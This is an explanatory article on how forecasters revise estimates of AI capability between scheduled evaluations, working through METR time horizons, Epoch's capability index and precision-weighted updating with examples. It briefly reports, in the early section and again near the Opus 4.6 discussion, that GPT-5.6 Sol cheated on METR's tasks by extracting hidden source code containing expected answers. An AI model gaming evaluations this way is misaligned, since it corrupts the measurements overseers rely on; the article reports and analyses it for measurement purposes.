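# How Forecasters Update Estimates of AI Capability Between Scheduled Evaluations

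## The gap between formal measurements of AI capability

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and predicting what later systems will be able to do. Its firmest evidence comes from formal tests, which a few organisations run by a fixed method, publishing the results at intervals of weeks, months or a year. Other evidence arrives continuously as AI companies release models and figures about them, researchers post papers, and users describe what worked for them and what didn't. A forecaster is therefore nearly always working between two formal measurements, with ageing results from the last one and newer evidence that is harder to interpret.

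The best-known series of measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit whose main chart is followed by AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The chart shows the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The log on METR's page for the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that METR added models on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026, and the longest gap between additions was 72 days. The last addition, on 8 May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 13 August, 97 days later, the log showed no newer additions, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement.

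Workload explains part of the gap. One evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR warns on the page that it may skip some releases. The test itself also had problems. With the May entry, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

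On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated time horizon plot and a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

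There are 196 days between 8 May and 20 November. In its technical release of January 2026, METR gave three doubling times for task length: 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. If one of these trends held, a forecaster who still used the May figure on 20 November would have been too low by a factor of 2 on the slowest trend and about 4.6 on the fastest.

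### Estimates and forecasts

A *capability estimate* is a forecaster's belief, with its uncertainty, about what the best AI systems can do now. A *forecast* is a belief about what AI systems will do at a later date, or when they will reach a stated level. The two are easy to confuse because charts usually show both the measured points and the line through them.

An error in the current estimate causes an error in the forecast. Suppose the task length is H today and doubles every d months, so that after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). If the forecaster's H is too low by a factor k, every later value is too low by the same factor, and the predicted date for reaching any given level is too late by d × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of four months, an estimate that is half the true value makes every predicted date four months too late. Forecasters usually fit d to the same measurements, so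 a latest measurement that is too low also makes the fitted doubling time too long, and the resulting error grows the further ahead they forecast.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes her forecast that went out of date in this way within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the longest task length METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend from there gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours in late February, even the slow 196-day doubling time leads to about 36 hours by the end of December, close to her 80th percentile. Even if her assumption about growth was sound, she would still have needed to raise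 the forecast, though the 12-hour figure was itself very uncertain.

A forecaster's estimate also depends on which systems it covers. METR's page covers public models, but companies have newer, unreleased ones. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, it found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's own document for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

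### How to read a time horizon and an ECI score

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timing. An AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it act in steps) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human working time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 0.8.

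In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of 214 minutes also does not mean that GPT-5 can do every task a person can finish in that time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and the tasks, unlike most office work, have clear goals that a program can check.

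The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI fits statistically to a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Scores should be compared by their differences, and it would be meaningless to call one model 2% more capable than another. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would mean a time horizon about 1.7 times as long. A single score also hides how a model's capability varies between fields. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it has 164 against 167 for Fable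 5.1, so a forecaster who cares about coding should rank Fable 5.1 higher. Anthropic computes its own version, the *AECI*, which also covers models it has not released.

### Kinds of schedule

A *scheduled evaluation* is a formal measurement by a fixed method, repeated at intervals or for each major model. Evaluations of individual models tend to be the most recent. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after testing the model on five tasks over ten business days of access. METR assessed whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Working this quickly limits the size of the test and leaves METR partly dependent on the company. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications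 and legal staff had to approve the post.

METR files its November report as a capability update for the fourth quarter of 2026, which suggests a quarterly rhythm. Yearly publications include Stanford University's AI Index and some of the large surveys of experts. A good deal can change between two yearly readings: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point to a survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. (That is a survey of forecasts, so it shows how far opinion moved and only indirectly how far the systems did.)

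Companies also set their own evaluation schedules. Microsoft's framework, for example, calls for re-evaluation at least every six months. This limits how out of date the company's own knowledge can get, but it helps outside forecasters only if the company publishes its findings. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that vague wording made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified, so a company can re-evaluate on schedule and still test only for known risks.

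### What arrives in between

The *evidence stream* is the information that arrives continuously between scheduled evaluations. Model releases are its most visible part. In early December 2026 the newest leading model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and users began reporting on it immediately. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. User reports like his and remarks by company staff are *informal evidence*, meaning evidence gathered without a fixed measurement protocol. One person's verdict on a new model is quick and may pick up things no benchmark covers, but nobody can say how large its error is.

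Company figures look more like measurements. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete real research tasks in-house. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

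Papers and analyses come out on their own schedules and often address the causes of progress more than the current level of capability. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. News reports come out quickly but may be several steps removed from the evidence. Newsroom America's item on the November update, for example, relays an MIT Technology Review article that describes METR's results.

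These sources are hard to combine because they do not all measure the same quantity. From data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates an 80% horizon on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap is expected, since METR times people who are new to the work, and an insider may need as little as a tenth of the time. That still leaves a factor of three or four, for which the messiness of real work is the obvious candidate explanation. Although both kinds of estimate refer to 80% success, their average would not be a meaningful estimate of either quantity.

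People still fill the gap with *nowcasts*, which are estimates of a present quantity whose official measurement has not yet come out. Economists make them for national income. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made one for AI when he used the AECI to infer that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond the range where METR considered its own task suite reliable.

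Forecasters can work through all this material in two ways. *Broad monitoring* means continuously scanning many sources, without a fixed question, to notice what matters. Mowshowitz's weekly round-up is an example. The issue containing his verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra opens with joint statements by American security agencies and by large technology companies about recent advances in breaking encryption. A reader waiting for the next time horizon estimate would have had no reason to look up that subject.

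*Targeted search* means looking for evidence that answers one question stated in advance. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. They concluded on 5 November that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI.

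### The case for real-time indicators

In the April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, with human researchers directing, checking and revising.) They propose an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting, in which forecasters track several leading indicators in real time, update their estimates as evidence arrives, and use systems that can detect a sudden jump as well as extend a trend. Their suggested indicators include time horizons, results on privately held benchmarks, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want decision-makers to name in advance the observations that would force a rethink, such as AI systems completing multi-week software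 projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

At METR's doubling times, the task length grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year on the slowest trend and about 17 on the fastest, so a yearly figure is badly out of date before the next one appears, whether or not transformative AI is near. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, a government that waits for each yearly report would also have very few chances to change course, because only two or three reports will come out between April 2026 and the end of 2028.

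The indicators are the weak point. Time horizons are one of them, but METR's log had no new entries for more than three months in the middle of 2026, partly because the tasks had become too easy for the models. Researchers can report their own *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up their work, at any time. But in informal polls at Anthropic, employees put theirs as high as twelvefold, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, as Infobae reports. Sarma and colleagues accept that each signal is imperfect and recommend checking several against one another. Such checks help to the extent that the signals fail for different reasons. Time horizons and most benchmark scores both come from tasks whose answers a program can check, so they are prone to the same errors. In METR's November tests, models kept improving on checkable tasks, but METR's staff judged that none of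 the evaluations the models designed were useful.

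## How far one result should move an estimate: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR added it to the time horizon chart fifteen days later. Its estimated time horizon at 50% success, as corrected in March, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's own trend had implied a little under eight hours. Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts after the result. How far they should have moved depends on how much of the four-hour gap was real, which can be worked out with a standard method.

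### Averaging the trend with the measurement

The forecaster starts with a *prior*, the estimate held before the result arrives, and a standard deviation that measures how uncertain that estimate is. The result also has a standard deviation, because of measurement error. The new estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by its *precision*, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to calculate in doublings (logarithms to base 2), where an error of one doubling means a factor of two in either direction.

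Call the prior m, with standard deviation s, and the result y, with standard deviation e. The formulas are:

- weight on the new result: w = s² / (s² + e²)
- new estimate: m + w × (y − m)
- remaining standard deviation: s × √(1 − w)

The prior here comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. It is listed at 320 minutes in METR's January table. Opus 4.6 came 73 days later. With the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, that is 73/131 = 0.56 doublings, so the expected value for Opus 4.6 is 320 × 2^0.56, or about 471 minutes. The reported 719 minutes is log₂(719/471) = 0.61 doublings higher.

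Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.72 doublings. A 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so e is about 0.95 doublings.

There is no published value for s, so this calculation assumes 0.6 doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. A new model may also fall some distance from the trend, which adds a standard deviation of 0.27. Summing the squares of the two and taking the square root gives about 0.6.

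The weight is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.90) = 0.29, so the estimate rises by 0.29 × 0.61 = 0.17 doublings, a factor of 1.13, to about 8.9 hours. The remaining standard deviation is 0.51 doublings, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4.4 to 18 hours.

If the doubling time stays at 131 days, raising the estimate by 0.17 doublings brings every predicted date forward by 23 days. Fully accepting the 12-hour figure would bring them forward by 80 days. On the slow 196-day trend, starting from 8.9 hours instead of 12 lowers the end-of-December figure from 36 hours to about 27, not far above Cotra's median year-end forecast of 24.

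The assumed prior matters, though less than one might expect:

| Prior standard deviation (doublings) | Weight on the result | New estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 8.2 hours | 5.5 to 12 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 8.9 hours | 4.4 to 18 hours |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 9.8 hours | 3.8 to 25 hours |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 10.6 hours | 3.6 to 32 hours |

The choice of trend has an effect of similar size. With s back at 0.6, METR's 196-day doubling time gives 8.1 hours and its 89-day doubling time gives 10.1.

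Setting e to 0.95 is a simplification that gives the new result less weight. It averages the two sides of METR's interval, which reaches 1.3 doublings below the central figure and 2.5 above it. The trend lies on the lower, tighter side, and using only that side gives e = 0.64, a weight of 0.47 and an estimate of 9.6 hours. A careful forecaster could defend anything from about 8 to 10 hours, but would need a very loose prior to defend 12.

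The calculation also mixes two versions of METR's method, because the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 date from before the March correction and the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 from after it. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a corrected figure for Opus 4.5 would be between 256 and 320 minutes. At the low end, the trend predicts 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6, and the updated estimate is 7.5 hours. The alternative is to use uncorrected values for both models. AIgazine reported METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. This figure is further above the trend's prediction but also less certain, and the updated estimate is 9.2 hours.

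### Only the surprise counts

Economists face the same problem with national income. The official figure for a quarter appears after the quarter has ended, while monthly data on jobs, production and trade come out on staggered dates. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, developed a formal method for updating an estimate of current growth after each release. Their model works even when some data for the latest months are missing, and it can show how much each release changed the estimate.

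Later work, including *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (2013) by Bańbura, Giannone, Modugno and Reichlin, spells out what drives each change. Before a release, the model already has an expected value for it. Only the difference between the actual and the expected value is news, and the nowcast changes by

change = b₁ × (x₁ − expected x₁) + b₂ × (x₂ − expected x₂) + …

where each b depends on how informative that series is about growth. Strong job figures leave the nowcast where it was if the model expected them to be strong. The Opus 4.6 calculation is the same formula with a single release, and w takes the place of b.

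This is a useful corrective in AI, where most leading models set a record because the trend is exponential. Lee notes that METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Two months of trend growth account for almost half of that doubling, and a forecaster should have expected that part. If METR had reported 7 hours 51 minutes, the forecaster should have kept the same central estimate and narrowed the range around it. A result of seven hours should have lowered the estimate, even though it would also have been a record.

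The analogy is limited because economists can estimate their weights from decades of past releases and check each nowcast against an official growth figure soon afterwards, though statisticians revise that figure too. METR's January table covered only 14 models, and no later publication will give the true time horizon of Opus 4.6, so the prior's standard deviation had to be an assumption.

### Four reasons an estimate changes

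An estimate can change because of new data, revised data, a changed model or changed judgement. If forecasters publish only the new number, readers have to guess which of these caused the change, and only new data is evidence that something has happened in the world since the last estimate.

METR's correction of 3 March revised its 20 February result for Opus 4.6 without any new test runs. METR had been fitting its success curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. A forecaster should replace the old value with the new one and recalculate, which lowers the estimate from 9.2 to 8.9 hours. A forecaster who instead treats the 12 hours as a second measurement and averages it in with the first will raise the estimate to 9.8 hours, because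 12 is still above 9.2, even though the correction showed that the original result was too high.

Revisions can also change the trend. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who adopts the new trend has changed the forecasting model, and the expected value for 5 February rises from 7.2 hours to 7.85, even with the same starting point of 320 minutes.

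When an estimate moves, a change in the forecaster's judgement is the hardest cause for outsiders to see. Suppose a forecaster comes to believe that progress is less regular than it looked and widens the prior from 0.6 to 1.0 doublings. The estimate for Opus 4.6 then rises from 8.9 to 9.8 hours. The forecaster may have good reasons for widening the prior, but the 0.9-hour rise is three times the effect of the March revision, and a reader who sees only the two estimates would probably attribute it to new evidence.

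### Counting the same evidence twice

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but in AI forecasting they seldom are. Suppose a second signal also puts Opus 4.6 0.61 doublings above the trend, with the same standard deviation of 0.95. If the two errors are independent, the average of the signals has a variance of 0.45 and gets a weight of 0.44, and the estimate rises from 8.9 to 9.5 hours. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.95² × (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.81 and the weight is 0.31. The estimate should then rise by only about 5 minutes, to 9.0 hours, rather than by the 37 minutes that a forecaster who assumed independence would add.

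METR's 80% horizon is a signal of this kind. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the measure's main authors, explains that the 50% and 80% figures come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not fully independent. News stories that repeat METR's number have a correlation of 1 with it, so they should add no information.

The prior can share errors with the result as well. METR tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, so if those tasks flatter AI models, both figures are too high. With a correlation r between the two errors, the weight becomes

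w = (s² − r × s × e) / (s² + e² − 2 × r × s × e)

For r = 0.5, an illustrative value, the weight drops from 0.29 to 0.11 and the estimate is 8.2 hours. This applies to estimates of the model's underlying capability. Someone predicting the next number on METR's chart should give the result more weight, because the next model will be tested on the same tasks, which overstate capability.

### Where the measurement gives way

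Lee reports that METR's David Rein has insisted the recent results are "extremely noisy". Most of the noise comes from the small number of hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. The problem had appeared earlier with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing.

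A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the successes seem real. Even so, on the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 would have been slightly below the trend's 7 hours 51 minutes instead of above it.

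Because of the curve's shape, failing a very short task can raise a model's estimated horizon. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will pass almost all such tasks. When the model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR recalculated the estimate as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

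The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. A rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on that number. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lowered the 50% horizon, which is another reason, besides the trend, to keep the estimate well below 12 hours.

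Errors that affect all models alike do less harm to an update. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the forecaster's estimate in hours is wrong, but the prior and the result are both too low by that factor, so the result is just as surprising.

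Doublings are a convenient unit, but they may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2023 includes this easier stretch, so extending it to eight hours may predict too much progress. In that case, Opus 4.6 was a bigger surprise than the figure of 0.61 doublings suggests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do.

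The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored the model's cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, over four and a half doublings above the standard figure. The standard figure's interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, so a forecaster who put it into the formula would give it more weight (0.38 against 0.29). But that interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts, not the choice of scoring rule, which mattered far more here. METR called none of the three figures robust, in effect giving its own measurement a weight close to zero. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that Sol was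 not significantly beyond the best existing models.

### Objections to the measure itself

Some critics think the time horizon deserves little weight even when METR measures it well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it is almost no guide to whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic because a program scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also says the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

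METR concedes much of this. METR's January note says that people overstate the precision of the horizons, and that the important result was the slope of the long-run trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors in the human times hardly change the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports that answer to the complaint about the sample, but it could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong. The January note relays a similar worry from METR's Tom Cunningham, that misjudging the length of the long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

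Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the vertical axis. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but call it a flawed premise to rate their difficulty by how long people take. Fithian's curve shows that human time does track difficulty for AI over most of the range. But on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found that the price of a programming job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether models succeeded. The January note's author admits not knowing why.

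After METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that it does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates, though it can't currently check this. According to the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Marcus is plainly right that horizon lengths for software don't carry over to every other field, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, which gives some support to the chart's growth rate.

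The defence of the slope works only if the gap between test tasks and real work stays roughly constant. If AI is always, say, 30 times worse on real work than on METR's tasks, a doubling on the chart is still a doubling in practice. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict if extended. His evidence covers one company over a few months and depends on his adjustments to OpenAI's figures. METR has begun to test the point more directly. In one task from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When the time horizon is surprising, a forecaster estimating AI's ability at research or office work should therefore adjust that estimate by only part of the surprise, though how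 large a part is still a matter of judgement.

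## Estimating a test result that does not exist yet from other benchmark scores

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, METR's chart had no time horizon for it. Astra had results on many other benchmarks, which give it an ECI score of 166. Many earlier models have both an ECI score and a time horizon measured by METR, so a forecaster can use the relation between the two to estimate Astra's horizon. The method works to the extent that results on different tests rise together.

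### How the ECI combines scores

One benchmark can separate AI models only over a narrow range. All weak models score near 0%, all very strong ones near 100%, and most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, join many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

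score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares the scale to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks.

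Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 in the paper, should score 88% on it, and GPT-4o, with 1.77, should score 33%. Capability can also be estimated from a score. A new model that scores 70% on this benchmark would have a capability of 2.28, the same as OpenAI's o1. If it also scores 40% on a harder benchmark (difficulty 2.6, slope 2), that result alone would give an estimate of 2.40. Fitting both scores together gives about 2.33, and the scores predicted from that estimate differ slightly from the actual ones. Two AI models can therefore be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

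Scores near the top of a benchmark measure capability poorly. In the example, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.23 units of capability, about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Faulty questions also distort capability estimates most in this range, because they keep the best models below 100% for reasons unrelated to ability.

Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 AI models. It excludes models from before 2023 and those with fewer than four benchmark scores, and uses each model's best result on each benchmark. It also rescales scores to allow for guessing and for known errors in the benchmarks. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% counts as 60%. The first version of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 40% there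 counts as 40/57, or 70%. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the corrected one.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) aligns a separate mathematics index to those two values.

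The formula fits well on benchmarks where more than 40 AI models had scores, explaining 81% of the variation on average. But it describes each model with one number, which can't represent specialisation, so its errors follow a pattern. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images.

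### From index points to hours

To connect capability with time horizons, Ho and colleagues took the AI models that METR had measured and picked about 60% of them at random. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon and used the other models to check it. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of 181 minutes, against METR's January figure of 214 minutes at 50% success. For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, it gives just under 4 minutes, about the same as METR's estimate. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The two datasets shared only about 26 AI models, and the line was fitted to about 16 of them.

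Combining benchmarks gave better predictions than a typical single benchmark. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data to be used alone, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon every time would have been more accurate, even though both it and METR's tasks consist largely of programming. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and such a small sample can easily produce a high R² by chance.

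In the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 index points apart, which corresponds to 0.84 units of capability using Sonnet's June 2024 version and 0.68 using its October version. One doubling therefore takes between 4.5 and 5.5 index points, which agrees with the five-point rule of thumb that Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites for the 80% horizon.

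An AI frontier that gains 15 points a year thus goes through three doublings a year, or one every four months. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 implies a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

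METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so the ECI score of a model that METR has measured already slightly reflects the result to be predicted. Refitting the line with today's scores will therefore make it look slightly more accurate than it is for unmeasured models.

### GPT-6 Astra's missing time horizon

Astra's score of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's 150. At five points per doubling, that is 3.2 doublings, or a factor of 9.2. The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, so the estimate for Astra is about 28 hours at 50% success.

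The fit gives a rough estimate of the error. The 17 AI models that Ho and colleagues list as examples have capabilities with a standard deviation of 0.37. If the models used to fit the line were spread about as widely, an R² of 0.85 means that individual horizons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.83 doublings. The line itself is also uncertain because it was fitted to about 16 models, and this uncertainty grows with the prediction's distance from their average capability. At Astra's distance, it adds a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings. The root of the summed squares is 1.08 doublings, which gives a 95% range of about 6 to 120 hours.

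Even this range assumes that the line stays straight well beyond GPT-5, the strongest model in the paper's list. An error in Astra's ECI score would widen the range slightly, since a two-point error moves the estimate by 0.4 doublings.

Since METR's tasks mostly involve software, a forecaster could also start from Astra's software engineering score of 164, which lowers the estimate to 21 hours. That is probably the better central estimate, although the change is small compared with the uncertainty.

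With an error of 1.08 doublings, this estimate gets a weight of 0.24 when averaged with a prior that has a standard deviation of 0.6. METR's direct measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 got a weight of 0.29 because its error was also large. An inferred horizon can therefore be nearly as informative as a measured one when the measurement is near the limit of the test.

The ECI estimate's errors overlap with those in the prior. Extending the earlier estimate of 8.9 hours for Opus 4.6 in February by 210 days, at METR's 131-day doubling time, gives 27 hours for early September, almost the same as the 28 from Astra's ECI score. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the leading ECI score has risen almost in a straight line with time, so both calculations mostly extend the same trend. The ECI estimate confirms that Astra is about as good as expected on benchmarks, but it adds little about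 how benchmark scores translate into hours at this level.

GPT-5.6 Sol provides a partial check. Its score of 162 predicts about 16 hours, which is between METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours and the 71 hours with cheating attempts discarded, but much closer to the standard figure.

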